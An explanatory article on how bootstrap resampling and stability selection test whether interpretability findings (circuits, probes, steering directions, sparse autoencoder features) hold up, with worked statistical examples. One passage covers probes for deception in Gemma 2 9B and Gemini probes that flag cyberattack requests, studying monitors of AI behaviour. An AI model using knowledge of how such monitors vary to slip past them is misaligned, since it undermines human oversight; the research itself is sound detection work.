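# Stability selection and bootstrap validation for findings about model internals

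## What is being tested when a finding about a model's internals is resampled?

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, not on rules that a programmer writes. Developers design the training but mostly do not know what computation it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the model's internals, meaning its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output), its components and the connections between them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count researchers as understanding a network's decisions when knowing the mechanism lets them predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

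To produce a finding about a model's internals, a researcher picks a model, collects inputs, runs an algorithm with certain settings and reports the result. Resampling methods repeat this analysis on altered versions of the data and record how much the result changes. Statisticians developed them for regression, clustering and genomics, where a study often has more candidate variables than observations. The same is true in interpretability. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model still used as a standard test subject, has 32,491 connections between its components, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used 1,000 sentences to search for the ones behind a single behaviour. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that in such problems a good estimate does not come with a valid statement of its uncertainty.

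### Four kinds of finding

A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification, the task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ..." with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others keep the name mover heads from attending to "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

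*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching, the basic tool for finding circuits, with three runs of the model. In the first run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and researchers store its activations. In the second, it reads a counterfactual input, "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it reads the Colosseum sentence again, but with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Researchers also patch activations from the counterfactual run into the original one.

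Patching every connection, or edge, separately takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt, so faster methods estimate the effect from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between an edge's two activations by the slope of the loss at the original input:

$$(z' - z)^\top \nabla L$$

Here $z$ is the activation on the original input and $z'$ is the activation on the counterfactual input. The slope at one point can be misleading, so Hanna and colleagues average it over several blends of the two inputs, usually five. They call this method EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG.

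A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's activations. Monitoring with probes takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in its Gemini models. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true.

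A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) constructs one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. A second model rated responses from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept the pairs in which one response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. The direction is the average difference between the layer 20 activations for the two responses in each pair.

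The last kind comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Most of the coefficients $f_i$ are zero. Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs on which its coefficient is large. When Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, one of the millions of features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody had specified the bridge in advance, whereas someone training a probe or building a steering direction has to name the property first.

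### The pipeline behind a finding

All four are estimates, though papers usually present them as discoveries about a fixed object. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) explain this for circuits in three steps.

1. Score each edge on individual examples. The score $S(e, x, x')$ is the change in the model's output when edge $e$ takes its value from the counterfactual $x'$ while the model reads $x$.
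2. Aggregate the scores. The target is the average effect $\mu_e = \mathbb{E}[S(e, x, x')]$ over every input that counts as an instance of the behaviour. Nobody has all of those, so the researcher averages over a finite dataset.
3. Select. A rule turns the averages into a circuit, for instance by keeping the 200 edges with the largest absolute scores.

The third step turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. Suppose the edges ranked 200th and 201st have average scores of 0.0101 and 0.0100. Changing a few prompts can reverse their order, so that one edge leaves the circuit and the other enters, although neither score has changed much.

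The other findings follow the same scheme, except for the last step. For a steering direction, the score on one example is the difference between two activation vectors, the aggregate is the mean of these differences, and selection happens when researchers choose the layer and filter the pairs. A probe's training algorithm finds the weights that minimize the total prediction error over the labelled examples. An SAE's training algorithm does the same with reconstruction error, using far more activations and no labels.

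### What a rerun can vary

The simplest rerun changes the examples and keeps everything else. If the finding changes too, either the dataset was too small to estimate it reliably, or the behaviour depends on different parts of the model for different inputs, so the average changes with the mix of inputs. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), a study across several models, a quantity estimated from only ten benchmark questions had an average that ranged from 14% to 65% across five runs. The first of those runs used the first prompts on the list instead of a random draw. On a sentiment task, these were all positive reviews, which produced a bend in the results curve that appeared in no other run. Resampling whole models instead of individual pairs in the data made the study's intervals two to three times wider.

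Drawing new examples from the same prompt templates doesn't test whether a finding depends on the templates' wording. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so every resample of that dataset uses the same 15 sentence frames. Rewording the frames is necessary to test whether a circuit is specific to them or serves the task more generally. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and token choices. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, against 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%. Someone who resampled only the facts would have wrongly concluded that the probes' performance barely varies.

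Changing the counterfactual input changes what the analysis measures. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, which removes both the original names and the repetition of one of them. If the counterfactual also repeated a name, the heads that detect repetition would look less important than they are. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's internal representation. On indirect object identification, the two methods identified different sets of heads. On a factual recall task in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that barely appeared with swapping. They suspect that noise puts the model in conditions it doesn't normally encounter. More data would not resolve such a disagreement, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

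The random seed controls different things in different code. In the circuit experiments in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), it picks the prompts, so changing the seed changes the examples. In SAE training it sets the starting weights, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn substantially different features. Such disagreement means the data do not determine a single answer. EAP-IG on a fixed dataset has no random step, so changing the seed tests nothing. Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical results either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), running the same code on a different graphics processor changed several AUROC scores by up to 0.21. AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

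A finding can also depend on the analyst's settings, which include the estimator, metric, threshold, layer and data cleaning. If two defensible settings give different findings, the published one depends on a choice that the data did not determine. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, had students in a graduate course clean the same medical dataset with guidance from a clinician. Models trained on the students' versions differed in performance about as much as models trained on bootstrap resamples (random redraws with replacement) of any one version. For circuits, Mahale varied seven analysis choices at once and found that the evaluation metric changed the conclusion most and the sampled prompts changed it least.

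The rerun that takes the most compute retrains the model. It tests whether the finding describes a way of training models or only one set of weights. Interpretability researchers seldom test this. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying training dynamics, observes that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, often at a single moment in its training. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) is an exception. The researchers retrained a detector with three new seeds, found SAE features afresh each time and applied a rule they had declared beforehand. Under that rule, the finding replicated in one of the three retrained detectors, although several of the separate predictions held in all three. A failure to replicate does not refute a claim about the original detector, and if that detector is in service, an auditor needs to know about its particular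 weights.

### Measuring agreement

For findings that are sets, such as circuits, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two 6-edge circuits share 5 edges, their union has 7 edges and their Jaccard index is 5/7, or 0.71. The index is 4/8, or 0.50, if they share 4 edges, and 3/9, or 0.33, if they share 3. Two 6-edge circuits therefore cannot score between 0.71 and 1, whereas two 200-edge circuits that differ by a single swapped edge score 199/201, or 0.99. The coarseness of the index for small circuits matters in practice because the circuits that Méloux and colleagues extracted from one Llama model had between 3 and 33 edges. Size differences also lower the index. If a 20-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge circuit, the two score only 0.50.

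A score also needs a baseline. Mahale calculates that two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would have an index of about 0.003, so an index of 0.1 is far above chance even though it indicates poor agreement.

Directions call for cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

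The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 0.71 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), which lie 45 degrees apart, 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −1 for opposite directions. Length doesn't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. In an activation space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.3 would be a strong resemblance, although it would be a weak one in two dimensions. Real activations tend to bunch along a few directions, which raises the expected similarity between unrelated findings.

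SAE features have to be matched across dictionaries before their stability can be measured, because feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore defines a feature's stability as the probability that an independently trained SAE contains a match, judged by cosine similarity.

### Repeatable, faithful, true

High agreement between reruns shows that a procedure is repeatable. Whether a circuit does the work attributed to it takes another test. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the original input while every edge outside the circuit carries its counterfactual activation. Let $b$ be the full model's score on original inputs, $b'$ its score on counterfactual ones and $m$ the circuit's score. Faithfulness is then

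$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

If the full model scores "Mary" above "John" by 3.5 units on the original prompts and by 0 on the counterfactual ones, and the circuit scores "Mary" higher by 2.8 on the original prompts, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8. The paper concludes that overlap with a known circuit is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

Neither repeatability nor faithfulness guarantees the other. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, heads that take over the copying only when the regular name movers are disabled. A network with this kind of redundancy may contain several different circuits that all reproduce the behaviour, and reruns may find different ones. An approximation can also make the same mistake every time. EAP gives an edge a score near zero when the loss is flat at the original input, even if the edge matters a lot further from that input. If the loss is flat at the original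 input on most prompts, EAP will still miss the edge when the prompts are resampled.

A faithful circuit does not by itself establish what each part does, so the claim that name movers copy names needs its own test. Wang and colleagues checked how often a name fed through the head came out among its five strongest predictions. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. Their circuit as a whole still failed the hardest of their own tests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accordingly score stability separately from faithfulness and from causal validity. They define stability as robustness to changes that should not affect the result, such as different seeds, small changes in settings and paraphrases.

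A finding can also be useful without being repeatable. Kramár and colleagues saw high variance between probes trained from different random starts, and took advantage of it by training many probes and keeping the best performers.

### Stability as a requirement of science

The general argument for this rerunning comes from the statistician Bin Yu. *Stability* (Yu, 2013) argues that reproducible results must, at a minimum, survive "reasonable" perturbations of the data and of the model. Her main case was a set of regressions that predicted brain signals from some 26,000 features of the film a person was watching. They predicted well enough for her collaborators to reconstruct films from brain scans. But the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, did not choose features stably enough to show which ones drive a given spot in the visual cortex. A selection rule that took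 stability into account removed 60% of the features and reduced predictive performance by 1.3%. Good prediction had not answered the scientific question, much as good faithfulness can fail to answer it for a circuit.

Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, call stability "a prerequisite for knowledge" and assess it by specifying a target, a set of perturbations and a metric. For a circuit, the target would be the set of edges, the perturbations might be resampled prompts and alternative thresholds, and the metric could be the average Jaccard index. They use prediction as a separate check against reality and exclude models that fail it before analyzing stability.

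Yu and Kumbier concede that deciding which perturbations are "reasonable" is a subjective judgement, but they argue that the probability models of ordinary statistics rest on judgement too. They ask analysts to justify their choice in writing. When the examples are independent draws from one source, Yu expects little dispute that the bootstrap or subsampling is appropriate. Whether the prompts in a circuit study count as independent draws depends on the claim. They do if the claim is only about sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. If the claim is about English sentences with an indirect object, the sampling units are the templates, so the sample size is only 15.

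## How does the bootstrap measure the uncertainty of a finding?

The most direct way to see how much a finding depends on its examples is to collect many new datasets and repeat the analysis on each, but researchers usually have only one dataset. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed drawing the new datasets at random from the existing one instead. For a dataset of $n$ examples, the procedure has four steps.

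1. Draw $n$ examples at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Run the whole analysis on this resample and record the result.
3. Repeat both steps $B$ times.
4. Look at the spread of the $B$ results. Their standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error, and the range from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile is a 95% percentile interval.

Suppose an edge has attribution scores of 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 on five prompts, with a mean of 1.0. One resample might contain the 0.9 twice and omit the 0.4, which gives a mean of 1.1. Another might contain the 0.4 twice and omit the 0.9, which gives a mean of 0.9. Over many resamples, the means have a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is the bootstrap's estimate of how far a mean over five prompts typically falls from the mean over all possible prompts.

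The bootstrap assumes that a resample relates to the dataset roughly as the dataset relates to the population. We can't observe the error in the original result, so we estimate its likely size from how far the resampled results fall from the original one. This estimate is reliable only if the dataset represents the population well, because even a million resamples of five prompts contain only those five prompts.

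For a mean, a textbook formula (the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$) gives the same answer without any resampling. The bootstrap is useful because it also works for many results that have no such formula. For example, it correctly estimates the variance of a median in very large samples, where the jackknife, an older method that leaves out one observation at a time, still fails. Efron also tested the bootstrap on the median of just 13 observations. Across 200 simulated datasets, its estimates of the median's typical error averaged 1.01, compared with a true value of 0.95. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a bootstrap error bar from a small sample is itself rough. Efron found little improvement in this case from adding a little random noise to each redrawn value, a variant that Kramár and colleagues later used for the Gemini probes.

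Each resample leaves out a good part of the data. A single draw misses a given example with probability $1 - 1/n$, so all $n$ draws miss it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

A resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and repeats fill the remaining places. If examples could not repeat, $n$ draws would return the original dataset every time.

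### Stable scores and unstable selections

A small error in each score can produce a large error in a circuit. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects for the edges of GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. If two such edges have mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, then with 100 prompts each mean has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, or about 5% of its value. Most people would consider both scores well measured.

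If the circuit has room for only one of the two edges, however, the choice depends on the difference between them, which is also 0.05. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.071$. The true difference is then only 0.71 standard errors, and if the errors are also normally distributed, the weaker edge scores higher 24% of the time.

| Prompts | Standard error of each mean | Chance of ranking the edges wrongly |
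|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 24% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | less than one in a trillion |

The scores of both edges come from the same prompts, so their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, prompts that raise one edge's score tend to raise the other's, so much of the noise cancels when the two are compared, and the chance of ranking them in the wrong order at 100 prompts falls to about 6%. Resampling whole prompts, each with all its edge scores, preserves this correlation. Scores from gradient approximations can be noisier. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeds their mean. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and independent errors, a ranking based on 100 prompts would put the two edges in the wrong order 36% of the time.

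### Support values for evolutionary trees

Efron's examples were mostly numbers, such as medians and error rates, whereas a circuit is a discrete structure. Biologists were the first to bootstrap discrete structures on a large scale. They infer evolutionary trees from tables in which each row is a species and each column is a character, such as one position in a DNA sequence. Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, proposed keeping all the species, resampling the columns with replacement and building a new tree from each resampled table. The support for a group of species is the share of these trees in which the group forms its own branch. Felsenstein suggested treating support of 95% or more as statistically significant. The equivalent for a circuit is an edge's selection frequency, the share of resamples in which the discovery method picks that edge.

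*Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees* (Efron, Halloran and Holmes, 1996) gives an example with 11 species of malaria parasite and 221 positions in their RNA. Two of the species formed a branch in 193 of 200 resampled trees, so the support for that branch was 96.5%. Because this percentage comes from a finite number of resamples, it has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/B}$, where $p$ is the support and $B$ is the number of resamples. In this example, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. Efron and colleagues consider 50 to 100 resamples enough for a rough value. Simmons and Norton (2014) cite a calculation that it takes 1,825 resamples to estimate a support of 95% to within one percentage point, whereas biologists typically run between 100 and 1,000.

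Felsenstein gave several warnings about the 95% rule. If two groups each have 95% support, confidence that both are in the true tree may be as low as 90%. Someone who searches 20 groups for a well-supported one should expect about one to pass by chance. The rule does not correct for this, whereas stability selection, which uses subsamples, has a bound on the number of false selections. Felsenstein also warned that the interval covers the tree the same method would find with many more characters, which is the wrong tree if the method is biased.

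Biologists nevertheless often read support as the probability that a group is real. In 1993 Hillis and Bull tested that interpretation on simulated data and on a lineage bred in the laboratory, for which they knew the true tree. *An Evolving View of Phylogenetic Support* (Simon, 2020) recounts that they found high support values understated the accuracy of a group and low ones overstated it. Their cut-off of 70% became a rule of thumb, although it was specific to the examples they had examined. Felsenstein and Kishino replied that support was never meant to measure accuracy. They interpreted one minus the support as a p-value for the hypothesis that the group does not exist.

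Efron and colleagues rejected the claim that bootstrap support is systematically too low. A resampled tree differs from the true tree because the dataset differs from the population and the resample differs from the dataset. For a simple numerical estimate, these two errors together have about twice the variance of the first alone. Resampled trees therefore differ from the true tree more often than the tree built from the original dataset does, even when the bootstrap is working correctly. The valid comparison is between the resampled trees and the original tree.

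They did find that support can be higher or lower than the confidence level of an ordinary hypothesis test. They explain this with a two-dimensional example, in which the data are a single point, observed at (4.5, 0) with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and each region of the plane corresponds to a different tree. If a rival tree occupies everything to the left of a straight line at 3, support and confidence level are both 93.3%. If the rival tree instead occupies only a disk of radius 3 around the origin, support rises to 94.9%, because some resamples that would have crossed the line now pass above or below the disk. But the confidence level drops to 91.4%. It depends on how often noise, starting from the nearest point on the disk's edge, (3, 0), would carry the data at least as far from the disk as the observed point, and this happens more often with the curved boundary than with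 the straight one.

In the malaria data, a correction for this curvature lowered one group's support from 96.5% to 94.2%, just below Felsenstein's threshold, and raised another's from 77.5% to 87.5%. The correction takes at least 2,000 resamples and about 20 times the computation. Simon adds that Susko showed in 2009 that one minus the support is not even approximately a p-value, though the 95% rule is conservative for a group chosen in advance.

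Support of 95% therefore means a 95% probability of being right only under particular assumptions. Efron and colleagues show that support approximates this probability for someone who starts with no preference among the possible data distributions. That starting point is hard to defend for circuits, since researchers expect most of a model's edges to matter little for any one task.

### Prompts from templates

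The bootstrap assumes that the examples are independent draws. Felsenstein called correlated characters the most serious challenge to his method. If 50 characters carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the resamples vary too little and the support values come out too high. He also passed on Walter Fitch's remedy for characters that biologists had split into several yes-or-no columns. If nine characters had become 20 columns, the remedy was to draw nine times from the nine characters and take all the columns of each one drawn. The same problem persists in genomics, where biologists join hundreds or thousands of genome segments into one table. Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, warn that the standard bootstrap can then give very high support to wrong groups because it ignores the differences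 between segments.

Prompts from one template resemble those columns. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of an edge's average effect between templates and $\sigma_W$ the standard deviation between prompts within a template. With $T$ templates and $n$ prompts, divided equally among them, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{n}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_T = 0.3$ and $\sigma_W = 0.4$, which give a total standard deviation of 0.5, as in the two-edge example. With 15 templates and 1,500 prompts, resampling individual prompts would give a standard error of about 0.013. The correct standard error is 0.078, six times as large, so the 1,500 prompts give only as much precision as about 41 independent ones.

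A generator can easily produce more prompts from the same templates. With 150,000 prompts, the bootstrap over individual prompts would give a standard error of 0.0013, while the correct one would still be 0.077. If template effects are independent between edges, the edges with means of 1.00 and 0.95 would still be ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time. Only more templates would reduce this remaining error, because additional prompts remove only the sampling error within templates.

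To include the template error, the researcher draws whole templates with replacement and keeps all the prompts from each. If some templates are paraphrases of one another, the researcher draws whole families of paraphrases instead. With 15 templates, a resample contains about ten distinct ones, and the resulting standard error is itself uncertain by roughly a fifth. Templates are also not a random sample of English. Felsenstein faced a similar problem with characters, which biologists choose by hand, and treated them as if they were drawn at random from a pool. Under the same assumption, a bootstrap over templates measures uncertainty for the kind of template that this researcher would write.

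Differences between templates can be much larger than in this example. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts from several templates for subject-verb agreement, the task of matching a verb to a singular or plural noun. They extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each prompt and calculated the Jaccard index of every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in another small model, Pythia-160M.

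When templates differ this much, a circuit from averaged scores depends on how many prompts each group contributes. The circuit can look stable when individual prompts are resampled, because that barely changes the mix of groups, whereas resampling whole templates changes the mix a lot. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Their evidence is strong for the two small models, but even there it doesn't rule out the more modest option of reporting one circuit for each group of templates.

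### Thresholds, maxima and the best of many

The bootstrap can fail even with independent examples if the analysis makes abrupt choices. Fang and Santos (2014) studied quantities calculated from estimates whose errors are approximately normal in large samples. In *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, they proved that the standard bootstrap gives the right distribution for such a quantity if and only if the function that produces it is differentiable at the true value. Their examples of failure include the absolute value of a mean that is truly zero and the larger of two means that are truly equal.

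Circuit discovery runs into both cases because it ranks edges by absolute score and keeps the largest. Suppose an edge has no average effect and a standard deviation of 0.5 across 100 prompts. Its mean score will be slightly above or below zero, and the absolute value of that mean will average about 0.04. Resampling adds more noise, which raises the average absolute value to about 0.056, even further above the true value of zero.

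Hall and Miller (2009) showed in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that the ordinary bootstrap fails for rankings when items tie or nearly tie. Items nearly tie when the gap between them is about the same size as its standard error, as with the two edges at 100 prompts. The stronger edge comes out ahead in 76% of datasets, but all resamples of a dataset share that dataset's error. The stronger edge would win in 96% of resamples if the measured gap were one standard error too large, and in 38% if it were one standard error too small.

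If two edges are exactly tied, the share of resamples that favour a given one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. In one dataset in ten, at least 95% of resamples would therefore favour the same edge, and larger datasets would not change this.

Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer than $n$ examples each time. With 10,000 prompts and resamples of 100, each of two tied edges would typically win between 46% and 54% of the resamples, so the tie would be visible. But a real gap of 0.05, which 10,000 prompts measure very accurately, would again look like a 76% preference. The researcher has to choose the resample size, which partly determines how close two items must be to count as tied. The best size depends on quantities that are hard to estimate, so Hall and Miller offer a tuning method.

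Choosing the best of many candidates causes a related problem, because the winner's measured score tends to be too high. Suppose a researcher compares 100 equally good probes or steering directions, each with a true score of 1.00 and an independent standard error of 0.05. The highest measured score will be about 1.13 on average. If the researcher then bootstraps only the winner, the 95% interval will run from about 1.03 to 1.23, which excludes the true score. Repeating the choice within every resample shows how often the winner changes, but the winning scores remain too high because the resamples reuse the examples that raised the winner's score. Scoring the winner on examples not used to choose it removes this bias.

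### Rules of thumb

Mechanistic Validity's *F01 — Bootstrap Stability*, an online guide to checking circuits, grades a faithfulness score by dividing its bootstrap standard error by its mean. A ratio below 0.03 counts as highly stable, 0.03 to 0.10 as acceptable, 0.10 to 0.20 as unstable, and anything above 0.20 as unreliable. The guide does not derive these limits, and elsewhere it gives 0.05 as the limit for "highly stable".

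The grades describe the precision of a single score reasonably well if the resampling unit is right. In the example with 15 templates and 1,500 prompts, the ratio is 0.013 when resampling prompts and 0.078 when resampling templates, so the same data get two different grades. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the mean is close to zero, and the mean should be close to zero for a component that does nothing.

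The ratio is a poor guide to whether a selection will hold. Both edges in the two-edge example have a ratio of about 0.05 at 100 prompts, which is acceptable by the guide's table, but their order is wrong 24% of the time. Whether a selection holds depends on the size of the gap relative to the gap's own standard error. With independent errors and independent prompts, 800 prompts make the gap of 0.05 twice its standard error, which reduces the chance of a wrong order to about 2%.

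For the circuit as a whole, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average Jaccard index above 0.8 between pairs of circuits from at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The same threshold can't suit circuits of every size, because swapping a single edge lowers the index far more in a small circuit than in a large one.

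## How does stability selection decide what to keep, and what does it guarantee?

Bootstrap support shows how often an edge comes back. It doesn't settle how high a frequency is high enough, or how many edges pass by chance. Stability selection is a procedure for settling both, and statisticians first developed it around the lasso. The lasso is a regression method that relates an outcome $y$ to many variables $x_k$ and drops most of the variables along the way. It chooses the coefficients $\beta_k$ that minimize

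$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_k x_{ik}\beta_k\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

The left term is the squared prediction error, and the right term penalizes large coefficients with a strength $\lambda$ that the analyst sets. If the variables are uncorrelated and each has a sum of squares of 1, the lasso moves every ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero if it would cross. With $\lambda = 2$, a coefficient of 3.0 becomes 2.0, and a coefficient of 0.4 becomes exactly 0, which removes its variable from the model.

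Tiny differences can decide which variables stay, as with the cut-off in a ranking of edges. A variable with an ordinary coefficient of 1.02 remains in the model, while one with 0.98 drops out. Selection is even less stable when variables are correlated. If two variables are nearly identical, a coefficient of 2 on either one incurs the same penalty as a coefficient of 1 on each, so noise decides between them. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes the lasso as tending to pick one of them at random. When variables outnumber samples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, so the penalty determines which is selected.

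### Half-samples and a threshold

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running the lasso, or any other selection method, many times on parts of the data:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the base procedure on that half and record which items it picks.
3. Repeat both steps about 100 times.
4. Keep every item whose selection frequency reaches a threshold $t$.

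An analyst who isn't sure which $\lambda$ to use can try several values and use each item's highest selection frequency. "Stability Selection" recommends a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 and reports that the exact value made little difference.

Their main example uses 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with the expression levels of 4,088 genes and the rate at which the bacteria produced vitamin B2. To create a problem with a known answer, they shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, using the same shuffle for all 4,082. This removed the association between the shuffled genes and vitamin production but kept the correlations among those genes. They had drawn the six from the 200 genes most associated with vitamin production, so these were fairly strong signals.

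The plain lasso still made only three of the six real genes stand out, whatever the penalty. Cross-validation, which sets the penalty by how well the model predicts held-out samples, gave a model with 14 shuffled genes. When the genes were ranked by selection frequency instead, the top four were all real. A variant called the randomised lasso, which also multiplies each gene's penalty by a random factor in every run, ranked all six real genes above every shuffled one. A shuffled gene can enter the plain lasso because it happens to correlate with a particular combination of real ones, and varying the penalties at random prevents some of these accidental selections.

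### The bound on false selections

Let $p$ be the number of candidates, $q$ the average number that the base procedure picks per run, and $V$ the number of noise items that end up in the final selection. For any threshold above one half, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p}$$

With 4,088 genes, a threshold of 0.9 and 57 picks per run, the expected number of false selections is at most one.

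The theorem makes two assumptions about the base procedure. The first is that the noise items are exchangeable, which in practice means the procedure is equally likely to pick any of them. The second is that the procedure does no worse than random guessing, so that it picks real items at least as readily as noise. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the second assumption harmless but concede that the first is stronger than one would wish.

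The subsamples have to be half the size of the dataset because the proof pairs each one with the other half. Under the two assumptions, the procedure picks a given noise item on a half with probability at most $q/p$. The two halves share no examples, so it picks the item on both with probability at most $(q/p)^2$. If the item reaches a frequency of 0.9, it is missing from at most 10% of the halves. At most 20% of the splits then contain a half without it, so it appears on both halves in at least 80% of splits. For a frequency of $t$, that share is at least $2t-1$. The average share is at most $(q/p)^2$, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it reaches $2t-1$ is at most $(q/p)^2/(2t-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ noise items gives the bound.

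Variables in real data are rarely exchangeable, so Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tested the bound where they expected the assumption to fail. They took the variables from two real genetic datasets, generated outcomes from a few of them, and repeated this in 72 settings. The number of false selections stayed close to the limit they had set, and stability selection found nearly as many of the variables used to generate the outcomes as cross-validation did.

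They also applied the method to the edges of a graph built from 160 of the bacterial genes, where an edge means that two genes remain related after accounting for all the others. There were 12,720 possible edges, and they set the limit at 30 false ones. When they shuffled each gene's values separately, so that the correct graph had no edges, very few edges passed, and sometimes none.

### A graph with 32,491 edges

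The same arithmetic applies to GPT-2 small. A natural base procedure would run EAP-IG on half the prompts and keep the $q$ edges with the largest absolute scores, which fixes $q$ exactly. The bound on the expected number of false edges is then as follows.

| Edges kept per run ($q$) | $t = 0.6$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 38.5 | 15.4 | 9.6 |
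| 1,000 | 153.9 | 61.6 | 38.5 |

To allow only one false edge at a threshold of 0.9, a researcher has to cut the circuit in each run from 500 edges to about 161. This also limits the final circuit to 178 edges, because the frequencies of all edges add up to $q$, the number of edges in each run, and 179 edges with a frequency of 0.9 would add up to more than 161.

Whether 9.6 false edges are tolerable depends on how many edges pass. They would be 2.4% of 400 edges, but nearly half of 20. The bound limits the number of false edges, while the false discovery rate is their share of the edges that pass. Castel, Zhao and Thoresen (2024), in *Comparison of the LASSO and Integrative LASSO with Penalty Factors (IPF-LASSO) methods*, list methods that control the false discovery rate instead, including knockoffs.

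Using more prompts makes an important edge more likely to reach the threshold, but it does not change the limit on false edges, because the formula for that limit does not include the number of prompts.

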